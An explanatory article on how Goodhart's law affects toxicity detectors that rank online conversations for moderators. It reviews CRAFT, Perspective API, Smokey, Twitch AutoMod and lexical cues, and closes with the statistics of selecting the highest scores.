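# Goodhart's law and toxicity detectors that choose which conversations to monitor

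## How a toxicity score decides which conversations get read

Content moderators look for online conversations that break a community's rules, or are about to, and act on them. On most large sites they can read only a small fraction of what people write, so a program often screens it first. A toxicity detector gives each text a toxicity score, a number that estimates how likely readers are to judge the text rude, abusive or likely to drive people away. Moderators then spend their time on the texts that scored high.

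Moderators want to find conversations where harm is happening or about to happen. Nobody can measure that directly at scale, so the toxicity score serves as a proxy. This makes the arrangement vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once people or systems optimise the measure. How badly this affects moderation depends on how the score influences which conversations people read. A small experimental tool for Wikipedia is a useful example of this process because its builders described every step and recorded what moderators thought of it.

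### Nine administrators and a ranked list

Schluger, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions*, interviewed nine Wikipedia administrators about how they moderate talk pages, where editors argue over what an article should contain. Administrators are volunteers elected by the community. They can delete articles and block users, and some also choose to moderate discussions.

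Moderators don't have time to monitor conversations thoroughly. One Wikipedia administrator (P9) knew of some 60 or 65 ongoing discussions that were always going to be at risk, but found trouble by being asked, or by skipping around and happening to notice something. Another, P6, could usually tell when a thread was going wrong, but might well have stopped following it before it turned hostile. Wikipedia's software offers no easy way to get updates on a single discussion. Moderators' time is limited even with paid staff and better software. The New York Times holds back reader comments until a moderator approves them, and Schluger and colleagues noted that even with algorithmic help the paper took comments only on its top stories, for eight hours on weekdays.

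All nine administrators believed they could sometimes predict derailment, which is when a civil conversation turns into personal attacks or other toxic behaviour. Four thought they could do it anywhere on Wikipedia, four only in particular settings and without much confidence, and one only on a handful of topics among people they knew. Five relied on what people wrote and the tone they took. The other four relied on context, such as the topic heading, the number of participants or how experienced those participants were.

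The researchers built a prototype and had Wikipedia administrators try it on live discussions. It followed eight talk pages that looked likely to produce fights, including those on Donald Trump, Kim Jong-un and global warming. Its main feature was a review queue, the ordered list of conversations that human moderators work through. Wikipedia's moderators already knew this format from Huggle, a tool that ranks article edits by how likely they are to be vandalism. A screenshot shows 78 live conversations in the queue. A thread about how to romanise Kim Jong-un's name is first, with a score of 0.776. A thread from the global warming page headed "Whitewashing alert" is third at 0.54, and the fourteenth thread scores 0.386.

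At regular intervals, the tool fetched the latest changes to the thread's talk page and used a few rules of thumb to identify new comments and match them to discussions. It then ran a model called CRAFT over the whole thread to produce a score. The score determined the thread's place in the queue and its colour, with darker red for higher risk. An arrow showed whether the latest comment had raised or lowered the risk. Administrators could click on the row to see the full text and the score after each comment.

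The administrator's options on Wikipedia are then mild, because the rules allow formal sanctions only after an offence has occurred. Some administrators join the conversation as a calm extra participant, while others leave one neutral comment or remind everybody to stay civil. P1 had mostly stopped intervening like this, because an administrator who turns up uninvited looks ready to punish someone.

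In the last step, which happens later and out of the moderator's sight, someone records whether the thread derailed, and this label is used to train the next detector. The prototype used an already trained model whose labels came from paid crowdworkers. Elsewhere, moderators supply the labels unintentionally. In *Trouble on the Horizon*, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019) built a second dataset from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. In that dataset, a conversation counts as derailed if a moderator removed a comment for rudeness or hostility. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil acknowledge that a hostile thread is labeled civil if no moderator noticed it. A thread that a moderator calmed down in time is also labeled civil, so a correct warning can be recorded as a false alarm.

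Administrators differed in how far they would rely on the score. P4 would "just pick the ones with the highest score", because it seemed "somewhat accurate". P7 preferred to use the arrows, inspecting a thread if its score was rising and leaving it if the score was falling. Three wanted to know how old each conversation was, because a thread with no new comments for a few days is probably inactive. P3 would trust a tool that highlighted a heated discussion but not one that recommended blocking somebody. That distinction is sensible, but it leaves the software with more influence than it may seem to have, because administrators can exercise judgement only on the threads they open.

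The interviews are weak evidence of what administrators do in practice. The researchers recruited their nine participants through one another's recommendations and interviewed each for about an hour, and P4 was predicting what they would do. Nobody measured whether the ranking led administrators to threads with worse behavior than they would have found by browsing on their own.

### Forecasting an attack that nobody has written yet

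An ordinary toxicity detector scores text that people have already posted. That suits reactive moderation, in which moderators remove a comment or sanction its author when other people may already have read it. CRAFT is a forecasting model that estimates whether a conversation will derail.

Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil reproduce a Wikipedia exchange that shows the difference. Two editors are arguing about whether Belgium had one political crisis or two between 2007 and 2011. One keeps asking for sources and the other keeps brushing off the question. No single comment is outright offensive, so a detector that scores comments one at a time would find little to flag. But most people reading the exchange in order would notice the tension growing before it ended in a personal attack.

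CRAFT takes the comments of a conversation in order, *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, and estimates the probability that the next comment, *c*ₙ₊₁, will be antisocial. One neural network processes each comment word by word and converts it into a list of numbers. A second processes those lists comment by comment and maintains a summary of the conversation so far. A small final network turns the summary into a probability. The whole calculation runs again whenever a new comment arrives.

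The researchers trained the model in two stages because labelled conversations are scarce. They first trained it to generate replies, much as one would train a chatbot, on a million unlabelled Wikipedia conversations. They then tuned it on part of a set of 4,188 labelled conversations to predict, from everything before the final comment, whether that comment was a personal attack (1) or not (0). Without the first stage, the model did no better than guessing.

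CRAFT responds to some extent to more than the words themselves. When the researchers shuffled the earlier comments in conversations it had flagged, its forecast changed in roughly a fifth of cases, which could not happen if the model were only counting words. On average, its first warning came three comments before the attack, and in more than half of the conversations it forecast correctly, a moderator would have had at least three hours' notice.

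CRAFT's probability covers only one kind of event, an antisocial comment in the thread. P8 disagreed with one high score, expecting the angry participant to "rage quit" instead. Wikipedia's administrators worry about losing editors, so they want to prevent that outcome too, but CRAFT doesn't forecast it. The model also can't distinguish the person who provoked a fight from the person who lost their temper. Schluger and colleagues warn against using it for that, because it learns correlations and doesn't represent causes.

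### Perspective API and what its number means

The best-known detector of toxicity in posted text is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. A website sends it text and gets back a number between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. The New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems.

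Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Perspective API's *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online* describes the score as "the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic". *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains that, in the training data, a comment that six out of ten raters called toxic got a label of 0.6. A score of 0.9 therefore means that readers are very likely to object to the comment, but people easily misread it as a measure of how much harm the comment does. A crude insult that everybody recognises could easily outscore a quiet threat that half the readers miss.

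Hartmann and colleagues doubt even the official interpretation of the scores. Jigsaw normalised them against an artificial collection in which half the texts were toxic, so in their view a score does not correspond to severity, to the share of raters who would agree, or to how common toxicity is on any real site. They also point out that the service scored only the first 501 characters of each text, without the surrounding conversation.

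A site can still pick a threshold, the score above which it flags a conversation for a person to read. Some sites act on the score without human review. The Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, an add-on for news sites' comment software, rejects any comment that scores above a set level, by default 0.8. Nothing in the definition of toxicity makes 0.8 the right threshold. When people review the flagged conversations, the choice of threshold depends mostly on how much the moderators can read.

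Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason and offers no direct help with moving to another (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). Hartmann and colleagues review these alternatives: Detoxify, an open model trained on data from Jigsaw's own competitions; OpenAI's moderation service, which has thirteen fixed categories; and "guard" models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which apply a policy that the site writes. On the support forum for Discourse, a program for running forums, Falco pointed users of the old Perspective plugin to the program's general AI and automation features (*Discourse Google Perspective API*, 2026).

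### Counting hits and misses

Schluger and colleagues thought CRAFT was good enough to test with moderators partly because its reported F1 score, 69.8%, was close to that of some models in ORES, a widely used Wikipedia moderation tool.

Prevalence is the share of all conversations that really are harmful. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful conversations that the detector flags. A detector can buy recall by flagging nearly everything, or precision by flagging only the most blatant cases, so researchers often report F1, a kind of average that is high only when both are:

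F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the original Wikipedia test, CRAFT flagged 77.1% of the conversations that derailed and 44.1% of those that stayed civil (its false positive rate). The researchers had paired each derailed conversation with a civil one from the same talk page, so half the conversations in the test derailed. The table applies the same two rates to 10,000 conversations, first with half of them derailing and then with 1%, a prevalence chosen only for illustration.

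| | Half derail | 1 in 100 derails |
|---|---|---|
| Derail, flagged | 3,855 | 77 |
| Derail, missed | 1,145 | 23 |
| Stay civil, flagged | 2,205 | 4,366 |
| Stay civil, not flagged | 2,795 | 5,534 |
| Precision | 64% | 1.7% |
| Recall | 77% | 77% |
| F1 | 70% | 3.4% |

Both columns describe the same detector, applied to different numbers of civil conversations. More civil conversations produce more false alarms, until a moderator would open more than fifty flagged threads to find one that derails. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil acknowledge that derailment is relatively rare in practice, and they suggest a stricter threshold for real use. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more of the conversations that derail.

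The prototype ranked conversations without a threshold, so each moderator in effect sets one by stopping at some point in the list. For someone who reads only the top ten threads, the threshold is the tenth score, which was 0.425 in the screenshot and would be higher on a busier day. The reported F1 doesn't quite measure how good such a ranking is. It counts a conversation as flagged if the score crossed a threshold after any comment, whereas the prototype sorts conversations by their latest score.

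Newer models have not done much better. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 forecasting models under the same conditions. On the Wikipedia data, CRAFT had an F1 of 66.5%, a little below its original figure, and the best model, Google's language model Gemma2 9B, reached 70.9%.

People raise alarms at different moments than a model does. In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) had nine volunteers read ChangeMyView conversations one comment at a time and raise an alarm when they expected an attack. By their second round, the volunteers had a false positive rate of 15.6%, against 36.2% for Gemma2 on the same 84 conversations, with about the same overall accuracy. The trade-off was that they caught only 55.6% of the derailments. On average they raised the alarm at a lower level of estimated risk than the model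 did, so they weren't simply harder to alarm. They also held off at moments when the tension was about to pass. The model raises an alarm as soon as its estimate crosses a fixed line, and in 61% of the moments when that happened, its estimate fell with the next comment.

Kim and colleagues then changed only the rule for acting on the risk estimate. The new rule generates ten possible next replies and waits if at least eight of them would bring the risk back under the threshold. On the full test set, the false positive rate fell from 34.3% to 26.7% and accuracy stayed at 70.9%, but recall dropped from 76.1% to 68.4%. Some of the false alarms therefore come from how a system uses its score, and would occur even if nobody manipulated the score.

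### Four ways for a score and its target to come apart

Goodhart's law comes from Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation, in writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, turn this into a small model. A regulator cares about a goal *G* but can observe only a measure *M*, and keeps every case in which *M* is at least some cut-off *c*. For a review queue, *G* is how badly a conversation needs a moderator, *M* is the score and *c* is the threshold. They distinguish four ways in which *M* and *G* diverge, which Garrabrant had first set out in a post called *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

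The regressional form occurs whenever a measure is imprecise. If *M* equals *G* plus random error, then picking the highest values of *M* also picks cases where the error happened to be large and positive. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably lose to the best player in the game, who in the post's example is 6′3″. In a queue, the top thread ranks first partly because of real trouble and partly because of error, so on average it will be less serious than its score suggests. The size of the error depends on the cues behind the score, which are features of wording, such as a banned word, that a person or detector takes as a sign of trouble. This form is the most benign of the four. *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that when random error is the only problem, the option with the highest score is still the best bet, so P4's rule would be a good one.

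In the extremal form of Goodhart's law, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails at extreme values. Height usually helps in basketball, but the tallest man on record, at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play. Similarly, the highest toxicity scores might belong to unusual text, such as friends swearing at each other for fun, where a higher score does not mean more harm.

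The causal form of Goodhart's law occurs when a regulator changes the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal, like someone who takes up basketball to grow taller. If a site makes people reword their comments until the toxicity score drops, scores will fall, but the comments may express the same hostility in cleaner language.

In the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, people with their own aims learn what is being measured and work around it. Someone who knows which words raise the toxicity score can leave them out. They can also stay polite while wearing an opponent down until the opponent writes the comment that gets the high score, a tactic Wikipedia's administrators call civil POV pushing.

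## What banned words, absolute terms and "you" reveal about a conversation

In *Thread With Caution*, Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022) asked users of ChangeMyView how they could tell that a discussion was about to turn uncivil, and everyone who answered claimed some instinct for it. One of them, P7 (a Reddit user, not the Wikipedia administrator with the same label), thought it was a bad sign when people addressed someone as "you", made generalisations, or used absolute terms such as "always" and "all".

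Absolute terms and "you" are attractive cues because software can count them without understanding the argument. Banned words are even easier to detect, since a site only needs a list. But a cue is useful only if it appears more often in conversations that go wrong than in those that don't, and memory is a poor guide to that comparison. Someone who has had a few bad arguments will remember the "you"s in them and forget the "you"s in thousands of ordinary threads. In the same survey, 78.7% of respondents admitted some uncertainty about their instincts.

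### Smokey, a detector built from rules

*Smokey* (Spertus, 1997) described an early program for recognising abusive emails, then called flames. Spertus tested it on 1,222 messages that readers had sent through feedback forms on political websites, including NewtWatch, which criticised the Republican politician Newt Gingrich, and The Right Side of the Web, which was conservative. Four volunteers rated each message, and it counted as a flame if at least three of them called it one. About 7% of the messages met that threshold.

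Searching for obscene words worked badly. Only 12% of the flames contained any, and over a third of the messages that did contain them weren't flames. Some writers were swearing about someone the reader also disliked. An obscene remark about Gingrich is abuse when sent to a conservative page, but it was unlikely to bother the people running NewtWatch. Smokey therefore kept a list of "villains" for each site and treated obscenities about them separately. It counted web browsers as villains on every site, because people swore about those too.

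Most of Smokey's 47 rules looked for particular constructions. When "you" came directly before a noun phrase, as in "you bozos" or "you people", 53% of the sentences belonged to flames. Spertus treated "you guys" as a friendly exception, but 21% of those sentences belonged to flames, about three times the rate for messages in general. When an insulting word such as "idiot" or "lousy" appeared near "you", the rate was 74%, though only 19 sentences fit that pattern. It was 20% when the insulting word had no obvious target nearby. The useful cue was an insult directed at the reader, which a list of single words can't detect.

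On a separate test set, Smokey caught 18 of the 28 flames and wrongly flagged 10 of the 432 harmless messages. That is respectable for 1997, but the test left out 42 messages on which the volunteers had disagreed, which were probably the difficult ones. Smokey missed some flames because they were sarcastic. Only one of the 70 training messages containing "keep up the good work" was a flame, so the phrase was good evidence that a message was harmless, and a sarcastic flame that used it could go undetected. Spertus thought Smokey was already good enough to sort mail, with the probable non-flames at the top so that a tired webmaster could read those first. A review queue uses the same kind of score but puts the probable flames at the top.

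### Who uses "you" before an attack

Smokey looked for abuse in messages that had already been written. In *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) asked whether the wording of a polite opening exchange hints at a later attack.

"Conversations Gone Awry" uses 1,270 conversations from Wikipedia talk pages, half of which ended in a personal attack. All of them began with a comment and a reply that readers judged civil, and every attack came from one of those two people. As in the CRAFT test, each conversation that derailed was paired with one from the same talk page that stayed civil, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising a topic that tends to cause fights.

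Conversations that later derailed more often opened with a comment that asked a direct question or had a sentence starting with "you" or "your". The replies in these conversations more often had second-person pronouns anywhere in the comment, while replies in conversations that stayed civil more often had a sentence starting with "I" or "we". In one derailed thread, about the article on the Dyatlov Pass incident, an editor asked why the article left out a particular theory, while admitting that the sources for it were weak. The reply began, "So what you're saying is we should put a bad source in the article". The reply isn't rude, but it shifts the discussion from the article to what the other editor believes.

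Zhang and colleagues found that the person who says "you" is often not the one who later attacks. When the future attacker had opened the conversation, the other person's reply was especially likely to contain second-person pronouns. The researchers suggest that this person was pushing back against a first hint of aggression, and may have made it worse. Who wrote the "you" doesn't matter for a queue that ranks whole threads, but if the software highlights the comment that raised the score, a moderator in a hurry could warn the person who is about to be insulted.

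The researchers also measured how well the opening exchange predicts the outcome. A model had to pick which of two conversations would end in an attack, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Information from the opening exchange | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Participants' experience on Wikipedia | 51.2% |
| Counts of individual words | 56.7% |
| Toxicity score from Perspective API | 60.5% |
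| Politeness cues and type of opening | 61.6% |
| Those cues plus the toxicity score | 64.9% |
| Human volunteers (100 pairs) | 72.0% |

The cues did about as well as the toxicity score, and adding the score to them improved the result by 3.3 points, so the two don't detect exactly the same thing. The score came from Perspective API, which had some advantage because it was trained on Wikipedia comments. But the researchers had also used it to choose conversations with low-scoring openings, which left it little to detect. The 61.6% comes from fifty features together, including greetings, thanks and hedges, and nobody reported how well "you" does alone.

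Cues like these pick up more than the first sign of an insult in the next comment. In the 282 pairs where the attack came after the fourth comment, the politeness cues and opening types still picked correctly 67.4% of the time, while the accuracy of individual word counts fell to chance.

The link between "you" and conflict also appears outside Wikipedia. *Linguistic Characterization of Divisive Topics Online* (2021) found that second-person words were associated with contentiousness in Reddit discussions of abortion, climate change and gun control. Contentious discussions aren't necessarily harmful, though, and some disagreement on those subjects is desirable.

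### How much "you" should change a moderator's mind

The size of the effect is easier to see on GitHub, where programmers share code and discuss faults in it. In *Toxicity Ahead*, Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025) studied 159 threads that turned toxic after some earlier sign of trouble. They marked 382 derailment points, which are comments where a thread turns from productive to negative before anyone has written anything toxic. Second-person pronouns appeared in about 43.9% of 1,371 ordinary comments, 60.7% of derailment points and 75.5% of the first toxic comments.

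Other groups of words showed similar gaps. Negations such as "not" appeared in 70.2% of derailment comments and 55.3% of ordinary ones. Reasoning words such as "because" appeared in 70.4% and 61.4%. All the differences were statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce them, but a statistically significant cue isn't necessarily useful to a moderator. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was between 0.05 and 0.13 for the cues Imran and colleagues tested, and they call the differences modest.

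One can turn the figures for "you" into a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the cue appears when there is trouble than when there isn't:

likelihood ratio = 0.607 / 0.439 ≈ 1.4

The odds of trouble after seeing the cue are the odds before seeing it multiplied by this ratio. If 1% of comments are derailment points, the odds start at 1 to 99. Seeing a "you" raises them to about 1.4 to 99, or a probability of about 1.4%.

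Of 10,000 comments, 100 would be derailment points. 61 of those would contain "you", as would about 4,350 of the 9,900 ordinary comments. Someone who read every comment containing "you" would read 44% of the comments on the site and still miss 39 of the 100 derailments. The absence of "you" only lowers a comment's chance of being a derailment point from 1% to about 0.7%.

A trained detector works roughly by adding up weak cues. But if the chance of derailment starts at 1%, it would take fifteen cues of this strength to make derailment more likely than not, even if each cue supplied completely separate information. In practice, the cues overlap. An irritated question such as "why don't you read the documentation?" contains a "you", a question word and a negation, and counting them as three independent warnings would exaggerate the danger.

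The ratio shrinks further if the software checks only whether a thread contains the cue. Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub*, had earlier found at least one second-person pronoun in about 97% of toxic conversations and 88% of non-toxic ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Even this may overstate the cue's usefulness, because the toxic conversations were longer (a median of 11 comments against 6) and so had more chances to include a "you".

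The GitHub figures may also be partly circular, because the annotators looked for derailment points in threads they knew had turned toxic. An annotator who finds "you" confrontational is more likely to mark a comment containing it as the derailment point. The Wikipedia study avoids this problem because it compared the opening exchange of every conversation, and it found a difference in the same direction. So "you" probably carries some information about derailment, but very little for a moderator deciding which thread to open.

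### "Always" and "all" may point to something else

There is much less evidence for P7's other warning sign, absolute terms. No study appears to have tested directly whether they are a sign of derailment. *Toxicity Ahead* cites P7's remark but gets this half of it backwards, presenting "all" and "always" as the generic alternative to "you", and it doesn't count absolute terms separately.

*Identifying Dogmatism in Social Media* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) comes closest to a test. Crowdworkers read 5,000 Reddit comments and imagined holding a well-informed opinion that differed from the writer's. They then rated how likely the writer would be to have a constructive conversation about it. The worst rating was for someone likely to ignore or insult the other person, or otherwise drag the discussion down.

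Words that express certainty, such as "always", were more common in the most dogmatic quarter of comments than in the least dogmatic quarter. The odds ratio, which would be 1 if there were no difference, was 1.33 in the paper's table but 1.52 in its text. Tentative words such as "possibly" were slightly less common in the most dogmatic quarter, with an odds ratio of 0.88. Second-person pronouns were a stronger sign of dogmatism than words that express certainty, with an odds ratio of 2.18.

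This is close to what a moderator cares about, since the worst rating mentions insults. But the crowdworkers were guessing how a stranger would behave from one comment, and their ratings don't show whether a fight followed. The crowdworkers also agreed no better than chance about the middle half of the comments, so Fast and Horvitz compared only the extremes. Most of the comments a detector scores on a real forum would fall in that middle.

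Word counts can also pick out a hostile comment for the wrong reason. One of the paper's examples of certainty is a commenter telling someone to be a hate monger "all you want". The comment is plainly hostile, but "all" isn't a sweeping claim there, and it would mean much the same in "eat all you want".

There is a little evidence that hedges, the opposite of absolute terms, predict calm. Zhang and colleagues found that opening comments with hedges, such as "it seems" or "I don't think", were more common in conversations that stayed civil. However, one of their measures of hedging, which matched comments against a list of words, was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for having tested many features. The finding also doesn't establish whether absolute terms such as "always" predict trouble, because many sentences, such as "the source is wrong", contain neither a hedge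 nor an absolute term.

Absolute terms track anxiety, depression and suicidal thinking fairly well. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone (2018), in *In an Absolute State*, measured how often 19 absolutist words appeared in posts from 63 internet forums with more than 6,400 members. These words made up 0.97% of all words in a comparison group that included forums for parents, students, and people with asthma, diabetes or cancer. The share was 1.45% in forums about anxiety and about depression, and 1.80% in forums about suicidal thoughts. The study subtracted common false hits that a simple word list would count, such as "not completely", "almost completely" and "hello everyone".

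Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues (2026), in *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression*, found a similar pattern in speech. They asked 144 people in Germany to record themselves three times a day for two weeks. Absolutist words made up 2.12% of what people with clinical depression said and 1.60% of what people with no history of it said. But individuals within each group varied by more than that difference, so nobody could use the count to diagnose a particular speaker.

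Neither study measured hostility, so the same words may also come before fights. The two studies do suggest that a toxicity detector that gave weight to "always" and "never" could send moderators towards people in distress. A forum might want to find someone who is thinking about suicide, but a reminder to stay civil would be a terrible response. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone also found elevated levels of these words in forums for people recovering from depression, where members often post encouragement. A word count would treat a supportive "you will never be alone in this" the same as an accusing "you never listen".

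The difference between the comparison forums and the suicidal ideation forums is also small, at less than one absolute term per 100 words. Most comments in an argument are short, so a detector's conclusion would depend on whether somebody happened to write "never" once.

### Banned words find the insult and miss the hostility

A moderator can usually learn more from a banned word than from a "you". In Imran and colleagues' first GitHub study, 47 of the 60 vulgar comments in threads that turned toxic were themselves toxic. In *Toxicity Ahead*, however, vulgarity occurred in 9.86% of toxic comments but only 2.49% of derailment points. A word list is therefore better at detecting attacks than predicting them, and it misses attacks that use none of its words.

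Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested how badly this can fail on Twitch, a live video site where viewers type in a chat. Twitch offers broadcasters AutoMod, which uses machine learning to hold suspect messages for a moderator. The researchers set up private channels and had chatbots post more than 107,000 comments from four existing collections of hateful and harmless text.

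With the relevant filters at their strictest, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages. It missed about 94% in the two collections that focus on implicit hate, which relies on stereotype and insinuation. It also missed about four-fifths of a set of real comments that human raters had unanimously judged offensive, so difficult cases don't fully explain the misses. Nearly 90% of the hateful messages it missed contained no profanity.

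To test how much AutoMod relied on slurs, the researchers took 110 offensive messages it had missed, replaced the neutral name of each group with a slur for the same group, and sent the messages again. AutoMod blocked every one. It was right to block the new versions, which were more offensive, but the originals were already hateful, and in this sample AutoMod blocked messages only when they contained a slur.

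AutoMod also blocked harmless messages that contained sensitive words, although Twitch's rules allow such words when the writer clearly means to be supportive. The researchers picked 20 sensitive phrases that weren't slurs and had a language model, GPT-4o, write harmless educational or encouraging statements around them. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these statements at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest one. This test was deliberately hard, and across the main collections AutoMod blocked only about 16% of harmless messages. It held back a message saying that all LGBTQ people should live freely, but let through one that proposed a separate class for trans students so that they would not "gross me out". A moderator who relied on the held messages would have seen the supportive message but not the hostile one.

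Adding context to the chat didn't help because AutoMod didn't use it. AutoMod blocked 35 of the 100 hateful messages the researchers sent, and it blocked the same 35 when they mixed in 100 harmless ones. Chang and colleagues heard a related complaint from a ChangeMyView user testing a tool that warns people about tension in their drafts. The user kept rewording phrases that might have signalled tension elsewhere but didn't in that conversation. Kim and colleagues point out that tense wording can also turn out to be a misunderstanding, as when a comment that looked sarcastic proves to be earnest.

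The Twitch results cover one tool, AutoMod, between December 2024 and January 2025, and Twitch may have changed it since. They don't show that every detector depends this heavily on banned words. When Shukla and colleagues gave Twitch's guidelines to several general-purpose language models, the models caught far more of the hateful messages than AutoMod did.

Violent words can be routine on specialist sites. Imran and colleagues list "kill", "dead" and "dump" as terms that a general toxicity detector can misclassify on GitHub. Programmers kill a process to stop it running, remove dead code that no longer does anything, and dump a computer's memory to find a fault. The researchers don't give an error rate for these words, so it is unclear how many false alarms they cause. A site could easily remove them from its list, but the detector would then need another way to identify a programmer who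 really is threatening someone.

### Toxic threads that gave no warning

All of this assumes that there are warning signs before a conversation goes wrong. In *Toxicity Ahead*, annotators searched 198 toxic GitHub threads for a derailment point before the first toxic comment. In 34 of them (17%), they agreed that there wasn't one.

That share depends on what counts as a warning. It was 37% (75 of 202 threads) in the team's earlier study, which drew on many of the same threads but marked a derailment point only if someone had already written an uncivil comment. In the later study, annotators also counted strained politeness, such as a comment starting "I'm terribly sorry, but". They can find more warnings this way, but only by treating polite phrases as suspicious, even though most people who write "I'm terribly sorry" are not about to insult anyone.

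In 37 of the 75 sudden cases, the first toxic comment was vulgar or insulting. A detector could catch many of those comments as soon as they appeared. To predict them, it would have to find a warning sign that the annotators had looked for and not found, even though they knew how each thread ended.

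## What goes wrong when only the highest scores are read

A moderator who starts at the top of the review queue mostly sees scores that are too high, even if nobody tries to manipulate the detector. The size of the overestimate depends on how the detector's errors are distributed.

### How much of a top score is error

In the simplest version of the regressional form of Goodhart's law, Manheim and Garrabrant write the score M as the true harm G plus a random error e:

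M = G + e

Suppose G and e both follow normal distributions (bell curves) centred on zero, so a positive value is above average. Suppose also that they are independent, so knowing how much harm a conversation contains doesn't help predict its error. What should a moderator expect G to be after seeing a score of m?

One way to work this out is to split G into a part that moves with the score and a remainder that doesn't:

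G = bM + r

Choose b so that r is uncorrelated with M. This requires b = cov(G, M) / var(M), where variance measures how widely a quantity spreads and covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Since e is independent of G, cov(G, M) is simply var(G), and var(M) is var(G) + var(e). With normal distributions, a remainder that is uncorrelated with the score is also independent of it, so r averages zero whatever the score is. That leaves the expected harm, given a score of m:

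E[G | M = m] = m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(e))

If harm and error have the same variance, the fraction is one half, so conversations that score 3 have an average harm of 1.5 and an average error of 1.5. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of the scores that developers use to train language models, gives a version of the formula for averages other than zero.

The fraction is the same at every score, so starting at the top is still the right rule. But the exact order among the highest scores is unreliable. If both variances are 1, a conversation that scores 3 is worse than one that scores 2.5 only about 60% of the time. The correlation between score and harm is 0.71 across the whole site but about 0.30 among the top 1% of scores, because those scores are close together while the harm varies a lot. These conversations are well worth reading as a group, since their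 average harm is 1.9 standard deviations above the site's average, compared with 2.7 for a detector that made no errors.

The same arithmetic can make a moderator look more effective than they are. Suppose the harm in a thread stays the same but the next comment brings a new error in the score. A thread that scored 3 should then score about 1.5, even if nobody intervenes. If a moderator had posted a calming comment in between, it would seem to have worked. This may partly explain why the model's risk estimate so often fell right after crossing the threshold in Kim and colleagues' study.

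### When a few errors are enormous

All of this depends on the errors following a bell curve, where very large errors almost never occur. An error more than five standard deviations above average should turn up about once in 3.5 million conversations. In a distribution with a heavier tail, such as a power law, doubling the size of an error divides its frequency by a fixed number, no matter how large the error already was, so enormous errors are still realistically possible.

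If the error in a detector's score is heavy-tailed and the harm isn't, a huge score most likely comes from a huge error in a conversation with an ordinary amount of harm. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if harm and error are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected harm among the selected conversations approaches the average for all conversations as the threshold rises. In that limit, reading only the highest-scoring conversations is no better than reading at random. If the error's tail is light enough and harm has no upper limit, expected harm keeps growing with the threshold. The paper is about training language models, but its proofs cover any score of the form M = G + e, where G is the harm and e is the error.

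El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, asked a slightly different question, which is whether the score still tracks the goal among the cases that a strict threshold lets through. They also assumed independence, and the answer depends on both tails:

| True harm | Error | Among the very highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Correlation fades very slowly towards zero, while harm keeps rising |
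| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Correlation is zero past a certain point, and harm stops rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Correlation turns negative, and harm falls back towards the overall average |
| Power law | Power law | The score works very well if harm has the heavier tail, and correlation turns negative if the error does |

A small example helps explain the negative correlation. Suppose harm runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 5. A harmless thread needs an error of at least 5 to reach the threshold, while the worst possible thread needs only 4. When errors follow a power law, threads that need a larger error to reach the threshold tend to exceed it by more when they do. With the exponent that El-Mhamdi and Hoang use in their plots, the harmless threads that reach the threshold score 8.3 on average and the worst ones score 7.7. The worst threads are still more likely to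 reach the threshold, but the harmless ones that reach it tend to rank higher in the queue.

In this example, a very strict threshold selects threads that are less harmful on average than those a moderate threshold selects, though harm among the selected threads never drops below the site's average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when errors are heavy-tailed, it may be unwise to select less than the top half, even if the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.9. Safely taking the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995, which no toxicity detector is likely to reach.

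That would be alarming for any review queue, but the rule depends on the assumptions, and it fits the case where harm has an upper limit. In one of the paper's plots, harm and error both follow power laws, harm has the lighter tail, and the problem starts only around the top one in four million. A moderator would need to know a lot about how harm is distributed on a site to say which case applies.

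Independence is also doubtful for a toxicity detector, because its errors probably depend on what people are talking about. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. The result changes little if harm G and error e are normally distributed. If their covariance is c, the share of a very high score that reflects harm is (var(G) + c) / (var(G) + var(e) + 2c), which is still one half when the variances are equal.

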